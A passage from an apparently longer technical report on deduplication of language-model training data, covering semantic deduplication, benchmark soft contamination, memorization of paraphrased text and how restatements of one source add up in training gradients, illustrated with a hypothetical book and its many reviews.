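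Penedo and colleagues deliberately left many duplicates in their dataset, which they built from 96 snapshots of the web taken over about a decade. They first removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, working back from the newest, and this deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. Models trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens did little better than models trained on data with no deduplication. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% that survived was worse training material than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing duplicates from groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing them from groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

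This choice affects the canal book because a review that stays online for years can appear once in every snapshot that includes it. If each of the 300 reviews were kept in 20 snapshots, the corpus would contain 6,000 review documents. The dissenting historians' articles would be repeated as often if they were on ordinary web pages, but probably less if they were in journals behind paywalls. Even after deduplication, a corpus can therefore contain many exact copies of a text as well as its paraphrases.

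Builders of book corpora may compare paragraphs instead of documents. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a search through about 1.4 billion paragraphs with SimHash, which gives each paragraph a 128-bit fingerprint of its wording. Small changes in wording change only a few bits, and two paragraphs count as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most five. To avoid comparing every pair, the software splits each fingerprint into six bands and compares only paragraphs that match exactly in at least one, which all duplicates must do because five differing bits can affect at most five bands. This search can find a chapter reprinted in an anthology, but a chapter retold in new words will have quite different fingerprints.

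### Comparing meaning

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a method that compares embeddings. On text it works like this:

1. A language model reads each document and produces an embedding. Abbas and colleagues used a small model with 125 million parameters and took its internal representation at the document's last token.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k clusters, assigning each document to the nearest of k centres. For C4, k was 11,000.
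3. The software computes the cosine similarity of every pair of documents within each cluster.
4. It treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates, keeps one document from each group of duplicates and deletes the rest.

Comparing documents only within clusters makes the method practical, because it cuts the number of comparisons from about n² to about n²/k for n documents in k clusters of equal size. However, the software never compares duplicates that land in different clusters, which may often happen when half of a review is about another subject.

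Abbas and colleagues trained small models on subsets of C4. Models trained after SemDeDup had deleted 20% of the documents performed as well as those trained after Lee's version of MinHash had deleted about 4%. At strict thresholds, the documents SemDeDup deleted were mostly pages made from one template, in which a place or a name varied. At looser thresholds, it also deleted differently worded advertisements for Nike shoes.

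Their paper distinguishes semantic duplicates from "semantically redundant" data partly by origin. Two crops of one photograph of a golden retriever are semantic duplicates. Photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks come from different scenes but add little to each other, so they are semantically redundant. The canal reviews are like crops of a single photograph, and an independent history is like a new photograph of the same subject.

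However, cosine similarity doesn't directly measure whether texts share an origin, so the threshold can't enforce this distinction. Abbas and colleagues expected loose thresholds to catch redundant data as well as duplicates. They set the threshold by hand to get a dataset of the size they wanted, trying values on 10% of the clusters and interpolating. A threshold set this way depends on how much text the builder wants to delete, and it may not separate restatements from independent texts.

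Embeddings are likely to be similar for a free restatement of the canal book, an archival history that agrees with it and a rebuttal that defends the engineers, as they were for rewrites and independent reports in Metales and colleagues' news experiments. A threshold loose enough to remove the restatement would probably remove the history and the rebuttal too, while a strict one would leave most of the reviews in the data.

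Deleting too much would harm the minority view. If the filter removed 80% of the texts on each side, about 60 texts blaming the engineers and 6 blaming the financing would remain, so the engineers' share would still be 91%. The corpus would also lose 24 pieces of independent research. The balance would improve only if the reviews were more similar to one another than the dissenting articles were. That is plausible, because the reviews share a source, but the experiments on SemDeDup measured only how well the resulting models performed, not which accounts of a disputed subject survived.

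### Which corpora compare meaning

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues applied SemDeDup to web text already deduplicated with MinHash, having found that such text still contained dense clusters of templated and highly redundant pages. Their method keeps 75% of the documents after SemDeDup, clusters them again, and discards those closest to the cluster centres, which are the most typical. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the result reached the baseline's loss in about 20% fewer steps, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was up to 2% higher. Discarding typical documents might thin out a large set of similar reviews, but it might equally thin out documents that give the standard account of any well-understood subject.

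*CuraWeb* (2026), a web corpus, also combines the two approaches, using overlap in wording first and embeddings second. Its clusters contained up to hundreds of thousands of documents, and as many as 99.96% of the documents in a cluster were duplicates. *CuraWeb* criticises the usual fixed threshold, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, for deleting too much near the boundary. It instead uses a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, and reports that this saves many useful technical documents. The vote does not cover restatements with a similarity below 0.90.

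NVIDIA's data-preparation software includes SemDeDup's steps, but many open corpora rely on wording alone. All three of Olmo 3's deduplication steps compare wording, and *Fine PT-PT Web* uses MinHash. Cost is one likely reason, since NVIDIA's software needs graphics processors for both the embeddings and the clustering, whereas Lee's methods run on ordinary processors. Penedo and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because removing small groups of copies seemed to make their corpus worse.

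After deduplication, developers may also change how often a text appears. The Olmo 3 team removed duplicates aggressively so that it could later repeat high-quality documents, and *Fine PT-PT Web* stores weights that let developers restore some of the repetition. A well-written review could therefore pass every filter and still appear several times in the final mix.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

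Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a real corpus for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions and studied how those duplicates affect models. Benchmarks are sets of test questions that developers use to score models. Developers try to remove these questions from the training data, because a model that has trained on them may score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. The team counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

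The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They embedded a 1% random sample of its pretraining data and all the data from its post-training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each question in two programming benchmarks, MBPP (beginners' exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems), they took the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity. A language model judged whether up to 100 of these texts per dataset were duplicates of the question, and a stronger model checked the pairs it accepted. On 190 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, the first model accepted at least 96% of the pairs with the same task and at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text posed a more general problem, so the counts are probably too low.

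Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Almost no pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, while between 60% and 85% of pairs above 0.8 were. So even a filter with a high fixed threshold would have deleted many texts that weren't duplicates.

The team next ran the filters that developers have published on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that each would have removed:

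| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words or tokens, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (s of at least 0.8) with a 13-word or 13-token check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

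No single filter removed more than about 6.5%, and MinHash removed almost nothing. These figures may be somewhat low because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which would have removed some of the easier cases. Most of these filters are also designed to keep test questions out of training data, a narrower task than deduplicating a corpus. But they compare wording in the same ways that deduplication does, and they failed for the same reason that MinHash fails on the canal review.

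To measure the effect on a model, the researchers used MuSR, a set of murder mysteries for a model to solve. Each story is generated from a diagram of clues, so they could make a semantic duplicate by generating a new story from the same diagram or from one with some irrelevant clues changed. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either semantic duplicates or exact copies of 125 mysteries, with reasoning written by a stronger model, and tested it on those mysteries and 125 others. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both sets with either kind of duplicate. Accuracy barely changed on a different set of detective puzzles, although Olmo 3 had scored close to chance on those before fine-tuning.

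Fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicates in the corpus left MuSR accuracy between 65% and 69%. The researchers conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains. This is a weak test for MuSR, because the closest match to its stories in the searched data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The comparison on MBPP is more informative. Accuracy on the held-out exercises was 46.4% before fine-tuning, 48.8% after training on similar non-duplicates and 53.6% after training on semantic duplicates.

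Those experiments used far more duplicates than a normal corpus contains, so the team also tried a more realistic rate. About 40% of the sampled MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were true duplicates, and 40% of 0.1% is 4 in 10,000. The researchers therefore took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. For comparison, they trained other models on the ordinary examples alone, or with four exact copies of each mystery. After ten passes over the data, accuracy was as follows:

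| Model | Mysteries tested | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Duplicated | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Held out | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Duplicated | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Held out | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Duplicated | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Held out | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

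Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. After ten passes, the difference between semantic duplicates and exact copies on these mysteries was not statistically significant in any model. With exact copies, the two Qwen models answered nearly all the duplicated mysteries correctly, which looks like memorization. Semantic duplicates gave smaller gains on the duplicated mysteries.

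The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. After five passes, semantic duplicates had made no difference to its performance on the held-out mysteries, and the gap that appeared later was partly due to the model trained without duplicates getting worse. The duplication rate is also less natural than it sounds, because it comes from beginners' programming exercises, which many people set and solve. The team found only a few duplicates of each CodeForces problem on average, and none of the MuSR mysteries. Because the team duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, duplicates made up 5% of the training examples.

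A condition that had little effect may be the most relevant one for the canal book. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and one version of its semantic duplicates reworded each puzzle but kept every name and value. Training on these rewordings moved accuracy from 36.9% to 39.2% on the reworded puzzles and to 36.2% on the others. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of the benchmark, but it is a reason not to assume that rewording always acts like repetition.

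The duplicates the team found in the corpus also differ from book reviews. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different-looking problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 9.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of the MBPP pairs were paraphrases in the same language. Many of these texts probably have no common source, since programmers often set similar exercises independently.

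More fundamentally, the experiments measured how often a model found the right answers to coding and reasoning tasks, and questions of framing don't have right answers. A model could learn to solve a type of puzzle from varied examples without adopting a reviewer's view of who was to blame for a canal. The book's cluster of 301 texts would also be a much smaller share of the training data. In a web collection the size of Olmo 3's, with 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, it would make up about 3 documents in 100 million. Spiesberger and colleagues used 4 in 10,000 for each mystery, a rate more than ten thousand times higher.

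## Whether rewording strengthens verbatim memory

Reworded versions of a text can strengthen a model's memory of the original wording, but mostly to the extent that they reuse the same words. In the most direct test so far, a paraphrase strengthened this memory about an eighth to a third as much as an exact copy did. This evidence bears on the third link in the chain, whether training treats restatements as repetition, and suggests that not every paraphrase acts as another full copy.

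Verbatim memorization occurs when a model retains the exact wording of a training text. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes it from factual memorization, in which a model reproduces the content in completely different words, and from stylistic memorization, in which it reproduces the form with different content. A model could learn from the book to blame the canal's engineers without being able to recite a line of it, so weak verbatim memory doesn't show that a book had little influence.

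### How researchers measure it

Researchers test for extraction by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues with the same words. For example, they might enter the first 50 tokens of a page of the canal book and compare the model's next 50 tokens with the next 50 on the page.

A model can sometimes continue a passage word for word only because the text is easy to predict. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after that data ended, which it could not have memorized. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. At 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Long matches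 are therefore much better evidence of memorization than short ones.

Membership inference tests whether a model's loss on a text shows that the text was in its training data. Researchers plant some texts in the data, hold back comparable ones, and measure how well the loss separates the two groups. They usually report the AUC, which in the simplest version of the test is the probability that a random planted text has a lower loss than a random held-back one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test can detect weak memory of a text that the model is far from being able to recite.

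Earlier studies, including one by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2023, found that models memorize a passage more strongly as the number of exact copies in their training data increases. This became a standard argument for deduplication, and most safeguards against memorization detected only exact repeats.

### What an altered copy is worth

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies strengthen memory of an original. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and picked half at random. They inserted each of these into a public-domain book, once in its original form and nine times in altered forms. They then used 100 of these books to continue pretraining four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters (GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B). Finally, they ran membership inference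 on the original passages.

For comparison, they trained the same models on books with between one and ten exact copies of each passage. In GPT-Neo, the AUC rose from 0.61 with one copy to 0.96 with ten. They could then look up how many exact copies, ν, would have given the same AUC as one original and nine altered versions. From this they calculated the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

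Subtracting 1 removes the original, which was always present. A ρ of 1 means an altered version strengthened memory as much as an exact copy, and a ρ of 0 means it had no effect.

When 10 of the 100 tokens were different in each altered version, ρ in GPT-Neo was 0.65. Rearranging the formula gives ν = 1 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.85, so the original and its nine altered versions together left about as strong a trace as seven exact copies. Put another way, two altered versions did slightly more than one extra exact copy. Across the four models, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10% of the tokens replaced, and between 0.13 and 0.19 with half replaced. These are the results for GPT-Neo:

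| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

Copies with every tenth word changed would almost always get through FineWeb's deduplication, yet they strengthen verbatim memory nearly two-thirds as much as exact copies do.

The model could also join separated fragments, which is why Shilov and colleagues call the effect mosaic memory. When they cut a passage into 20-token pieces and put ten random tokens between the pieces, ρ was still 0.70. A review that quotes a paragraph of the canal book in pieces, with comments in between, may have a similar effect. When the researchers scattered the same 20-token pieces through the training data, ρ fell to 0.48. Word order mattered more than the inserted tokens, since reversing the relative order of 10% of the token pairs lowered ρ to about 0.53.

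Extraction gave a similar but weaker pattern. Even after ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B could complete only 4 of the 100 planted passages perfectly from their first 50 tokens. The researchers also scored how closely its continuations matched the originals using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.175 after ten exact copies, 0.108 after one original and nine versions with 10% of the tokens replaced, and 0.062 after the original alone. It was also 0.062 when the nine versions had half their tokens replaced, so membership inference could detect the effect of those versions, but they did not help the model reproduce the passage.

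### Shared words or shared meaning

A paraphrase usually shares both words and meaning with its source, so Shilov and colleagues ran two experiments to separate their effects. In the first, they replaced 10 tokens with either random tokens or ones that another model rated as likely in that position. The likely tokens gave a ρ of 0.65 and the random ones 0.54. Replacing 15 tokens with likely ones gave 0.52, so keeping the passage sensible raised ρ slightly less than keeping five more of its original tokens.

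However, this experiment tests fluency better than it tests meaning, because a likely word can change the meaning. "The canal failed because its investors" is as natural as the original sentence about engineers, but it supports the opposing view.

In the second experiment, three language models each wrote nine paraphrases of every planted passage, and the researchers trained GPT-Neo on the originals and the paraphrases. The table compares the results with those for random replacements, which damage the meaning but keep most of the wording. The last two columns show how much of the original's wording the altered versions kept on average.

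| Altered versions | ρ | Single tokens shared | Four-token runs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 37 | 8 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 56 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 29 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 | 93 | 53 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 | 90 | 42 |
| 25 tokens replaced at random | 0.29 | 88 | 33 |

Passages with 15 random tokens strengthened memory more than any paraphrase did. Among the paraphrases, ρ rose with the amount of shared wording. The researchers conclude that this kind of memory is "predominantly syntactic", meaning that it depends much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. They don't rule out some contribution from meaning.

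In the table, GPT-4o's paraphrases shared less wording with the originals than the passages with 25 random replacements did, but had a higher ρ. Shared meaning could explain the difference, but so could the disruption that random tokens cause. GPT-4o may also have kept the meaning more accurately than the two smaller models, in which case part of the rise in ρ among the paraphrases would be due to meaning.

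Results also depend on how memorization is measured. Membership inference on the original passage measures how probable its exact tokens are under the model, so text with the same meaning can raise the score only by making that wording more likely. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) instead measures memorization by the similarity of embeddings, and reports far higher rates than earlier work on wording would suggest. But a competent model will often write something close in meaning to a document it has never seen, so this kind of measure especially needs the kind of comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend.

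Even a small ρ could matter in a large cluster. If 300 reviewers paraphrased the same passage of the canal book and each paraphrase had a ρ of 0.13, they would strengthen verbatim memory of the passage as much as 39 exact copies would. This assumes the effect keeps adding up at the same rate beyond nine paraphrases, the most the experiment tested. Real reviewers also choose different passages and compress whole chapters into a sentence, so most pages of the book would get much less reinforcement, and a slogan or a much-quoted sentence would get the most.

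### Near-copies in a real corpus

Shilov and colleagues also counted the fuzzy duplicates that remain in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, after document-level deduplication. They chose 100 passages of 100 tokens that each occurred about 1,000 times. They then scanned 5% of the corpus for passages that differed from these by at most 50 inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, and scaled up the counts.

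Besides its 1,000 exact copies, the average passage had about 3,000 fuzzy duplicates within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. When the researchers planted real fuzzy duplicates from the corpus in their training books, ρ was 0.71 for those within 10 edits and 0.32 for those with 41 to 50. At 0.71, the 3,000 closest duplicates would add as much to memorization as about 2,100 exact copies, more than the 1,000 actual exact copies add. Deleting everything that shares a run of 50 tokens with the passage would still leave about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates within 20 edits.

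The researchers picked these passages because they were heavily repeated, and they don't expect a random passage to have many fuzzy duplicates. Still, more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times. The examples include software licences, excerpts from books, and Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow one template. A search by token edits would miss a freely worded book review, so the counts cover near-copies but not restatements.

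Experiments that delete exact copies and retrain give further evidence that near-copies can teach a model exact wording. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers checked a random few of these and found near-copies in the data every time. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models completed only about 1%, and more of those completions were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

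Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences it had never seen verbatim. Cooper and colleagues object to treating such sequences as absent from the training data, because the model saw near-duplicates of them. The disagreement is about what counts as training on a text, and the near-copies had the same effect under either definition.

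### Paraphrases and dilution in the Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models from scratch, which is closer to normal practice than further training an existing model. They trained the main models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For some versions, they added planted texts to this data, each repeated up to 256 times. The planted texts made up less than 0.1% of the tokens.

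One test used pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The researchers planted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair in the training data and checked which of the two the models rated as more probable. With as few as four copies, the models rated the planted sentence higher more often than chance, so they had retained something about its wording. The test doesn't rule out an effect of meaning, because the other sentence may also have become more probable, by a smaller amount.

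In another test, the team replaced repeated copies of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with a different paraphrase each time. Models with 1 and 8 billion parameters then answered the original questions no better than chance, although paraphrased biographies did teach the same models facts about people. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, found gains when they fine-tuned stronger models on semantic duplicates of murder mysteries. The weakness of the Hubble models may partly explain the difference. Without planted text, the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

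Wei and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of book reviews when they compared popular and obscure books. They planted passages from Project Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100. They expected models to memorize the popular books better, because other texts in the corpus would be more likely to discuss them. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger model showed only a slight one. This suggests that discussion of a book does little to help models memorize its wording, although the passages were random 1,000-character excerpts that reviewers may never have mentioned.

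The Hubble models also show how memory depends on the number of exact copies and on model size. These are the AUCs, based on loss, for passages from obscure books in models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies planted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

The same number of copies left a weaker memory in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion, an effect Wei's team calls dilution. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to 480 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. The canal book's 300 derivative texts would fall short of that even if they were all exact copies. But dilution would also weaken memory of the thirty dissenting articles, so it wouldn't by itself change the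 balance between the two accounts.

Timing also mattered. When the researchers planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. The model memorized texts planted only in the last quarter more strongly than texts spread throughout training. Shuffling a corpus would normally scatter reviews of one book throughout it, so the book's phrases would keep appearing until the end of training.

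### Whether larger models behave the same way

Within the GPT-Neo family, ρ was similar in the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and slightly higher in the one with 125 million, but this is a narrow range of small models. The planted passages and their altered versions also made up about 1% of the 8.8 million tokens of extra training, a far higher share than one book's cluster would have in a web corpus. Shilov and colleagues caution that the balance between wording and meaning could differ in larger models trained from scratch.

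Two findings give some reason to expect a change. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on garbled versions of a text, and the larger models were generally better at reconstructing the original. Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with the same meaning push the weights in more similar directions in stronger models. Neither result gives a value of ρ for paraphrases in a current model, and no known study has measured it.

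Large models can memorize much of a book. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, to measure how much of the apparent memorization went beyond predicting likely text. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Most of the memorized text would never appear in normal use. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Famous books attract more reviews, but also more quotations and pirated copies, and four books are too few to separate these possible causes.

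Training methods can affect verbatim memory as much as model size does. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, found no verbatim memorization at either size of book passages planted up to 128 times. The developers used Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn an unbroken passage. Near-copies may weaken this protection, because Liu and colleagues found that models could fill the gaps when different versions of a text had gaps in different places. The remaining tokens still train the model, so a model that couldn't recite the canal book might have learned its framing that the engineers were to blame.

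## How similar documents add up during training

During training, each document changes the model's weights in some direction, and changes in similar directions add up. Translations and lightly damaged copies of a document change the weights in more similar directions in stronger models than in weaker ones. If the same is true of reviews and summaries of a source, the effect of their shared framing will grow with each new text, while the effects of their different wordings will partly cancel out.

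This push is called the *gradient*. It is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction that would lower the loss on a document fastest. (Mathematicians give it the opposite sign, which makes no difference here.) The training program averages the gradients of a batch of documents and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The average of two equally long gradients is as long as either one if they point in the same direction, about 71% as long if they are at right angles, and zero if they point in opposite directions.

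A change to the model that helps many similar examples gets a contribution from each of them, so it grows larger than a change that helps only one. Chatterjee (2020) proposed in *Coherent Gradients* that this explains why neural networks learn general patterns even though they can memorize random data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measures the agreement between gradients using a score based on the average dot product between pairs. The score is 1 if all the gradients are identical. For equally long gradients at right angles, it is one divided by their number, so 400 exact copies of a page would score 1 and 400 unrelated pages about 0.0025. Restatements of one source should fall in between.

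### Whether the same meaning gives the same push

Kazdan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They cut each document to at most 2,000 tokens and computed its gradient across all of a model's weights. They then altered each document in six ways and computed the gradient of each altered copy. Three alterations damaged the text by replacing about 5% of the characters, deleting about 5% of the words, or capitalising every other character. The other three were machine translations into Chinese, French and German.

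The researchers compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

In the weaker models, the gradients of several kinds of altered copy were no more similar to those of their originals than the gradients of unrelated English documents were to each other, and some were less similar. A French translation, for example, shares its original's meaning but not its language, and language had more effect on the gradient in these models. In stronger models, altered copies were consistently closer to their originals than unrelated documents were to each other. Early in training, gradient similarity was almost useless for telling an altered copy from an unrelated document. It became more useful with further training, and larger models reached any given accuracy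 in fewer steps.

A test can tell translations from unrelated documents even if they are far from acting as duplicates in training, though. If every translation had a cosine similarity of 0.2 to its original and no unrelated pair exceeded 0.1, the test would be perfectly accurate, but most of each translation's effect on the model would still be in a direction the original doesn't share.

An earlier study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), found a similar trend with a different method. It used influence functions, which estimate how much a training text affects the probability of a given output. The study took the ten English training sequences with the most influence on each of two English queries, then measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those queries. The sequences had almost no influence on the translations in a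 model with 810 million parameters, but their influence increased with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

In contrast, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that benchmarks with the same answer format, such as a single letter, had similar gradients even when the tasks differed, while benchmarks with different formats had a similarity near zero. Questions from the same benchmark with different answer formats had less similar gradients than questions from different benchmarks with the same format. This held across model sizes, model families and stages of training. Answer format also affected LESS, a method that chooses training data by comparing gradients. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LESS chose examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict.

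The two results may be compatible, because a translated essay keeps the original's format, including its approximate length and order of paragraphs. A single-letter answer also contains little content, so format may matter less in long prose. But derivative texts come in many formats, including reviews, quizzes, podcast transcripts and encyclopedia articles. If format affects gradients more than content does, a book review's gradient could be more similar to those of other books' reviews than to that of a study guide to the same book. Kazdan and colleagues did not test summaries or reviews. These drop most of a source's sentences and add new ones, so their gradients may be much less similar than those of translations.

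### Near neighbours in a large corpus

Stronger models usually train on larger corpora, which contain more documents with similar meanings. To measure this, Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from the same collection. They drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour, the other document in the sample with the most similar embedding.

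If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the average gap between neighbours (1 minus their cosine similarity) would follow a power law:

gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

Here N is the number of documents and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. For samples of up to about a million documents, the results fitted this power law, in which every tenfold increase in the sample shrinks the gap by the same factor. In samples of more than 10 million, the gap shrank much faster, so large samples contained many more near neighbours than expected from small ones.

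This is probably partly because small samples rarely include two documents from the same cluster. Suppose 400 of the 190 million documents restate one essay. On average, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain 0.02 of them, a sample of a million about 2, and a sample of 100 million about 210. A developer who checked only a small sample would conclude that the essay had no restatements.

The departure from the power law came about ten times sooner in Recycling-the-Web, a fully synthetic corpus of 44 million documents. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that synthetic data is less diverse in meaning. Corpus size may explain some of the difference, because a sample of a given size is about four times as likely to include any particular document's partner when it is drawn from 44 million documents as when it is drawn from 190 million.

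In either corpus, the near neighbours may be independent texts on one subject as well as derivative texts.

### Effective sample size

To calculate what this redundancy does to training, Kazdan and colleagues split the gradient g of a document into three parts:

g = μ + δ + ξ

The global part, μ, is common to all documents and might include a push towards ordinary spelling and grammar. The semantic part, δ, is common to all texts with the same meaning. The surface part, ξ, is particular to one text and depends on its language, wording and layout.

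Leaving out the global part, they define ρ as the semantic part's share of what remains, measured by average squared length:

ρ = (average of |δ|²) / (average of |g − μ|²)

If the surface parts of different texts are unrelated, ρ is also roughly the cosine similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, after the global part is removed. Shilov and colleagues used a different ρ to measure verbatim memory, which depends mostly on shared tokens.

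The calculation also needs a measure of how many different meanings the corpus contains. If w is the share of documents with a particular meaning, then the sum of w² over all meanings is the chance that two randomly chosen documents mean the same thing. The effective number of meanings is the inverse:

K_eff = 1 / Σw²

With 1,000 equally common meanings, K_eff is 1,000. If half of the documents had one meaning and the rest were spread evenly over the other 999, K_eff would be only about 4.

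From these quantities, Kazdan and colleagues derive an effective sample size for n documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff)

This is the number of unrelated documents whose average gradient would be about as steady as the average over the n actual documents. Take 10,000 documents with a K_eff of 1,000. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 9,999/1,000, or about 2, which leaves about 5,000 effective documents. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is about 6, which leaves about 1,670. Adding more documents without adding new meanings gives the following results:

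| Documents | n_eff if ρ = 0.1 | n_eff if ρ = 0.5 | n_eff if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,670 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 9,090 | 1,960 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 2,000 | 999 |

The effective number of documents approaches a ceiling of K_eff/ρ, however many the developer adds. The gradient tests suggest that ρ rises as models become more capable, so the same corpus would contain fewer effective documents for a stronger model. The values of ρ in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured ρ for the reviews of a book.

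### How a shared framing accumulates

Effective sample size describes the redundancy of a whole corpus and doesn't show which of two rival accounts will influence the model more. Kazdan and colleagues don't discuss framing, but their decomposition can be extended to compare the accounts.

Suppose m texts restate one source, and each has the same semantic part δ and a surface part of its own. Leaving out the global part, the sum of their gradients is:

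mδ + (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₘ)

The shared push is m times as long as δ. The surface parts point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel. The squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths plus the dot products between different surface parts, which average out to zero. If each surface part has length |ξ|, their sum is therefore about √m × |ξ| long. As m increases, the shared push grows faster than the surface push.

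The table shows this for ρ = 0.1, with each text's gradient scaled to a length of 1:

| Restatements | Length of shared push | Length of combined surface push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 32 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 126 | 19 |

In a single restatement, the surface part is three times as long as the shared part. After 400 restatements, the shared push is nearly seven times as long as the combined surface push. Even if ρ were 0.01, the shared push would exceed the surface push after 99 texts. The restatements' common content can therefore dominate even when their gradients are far from identical.

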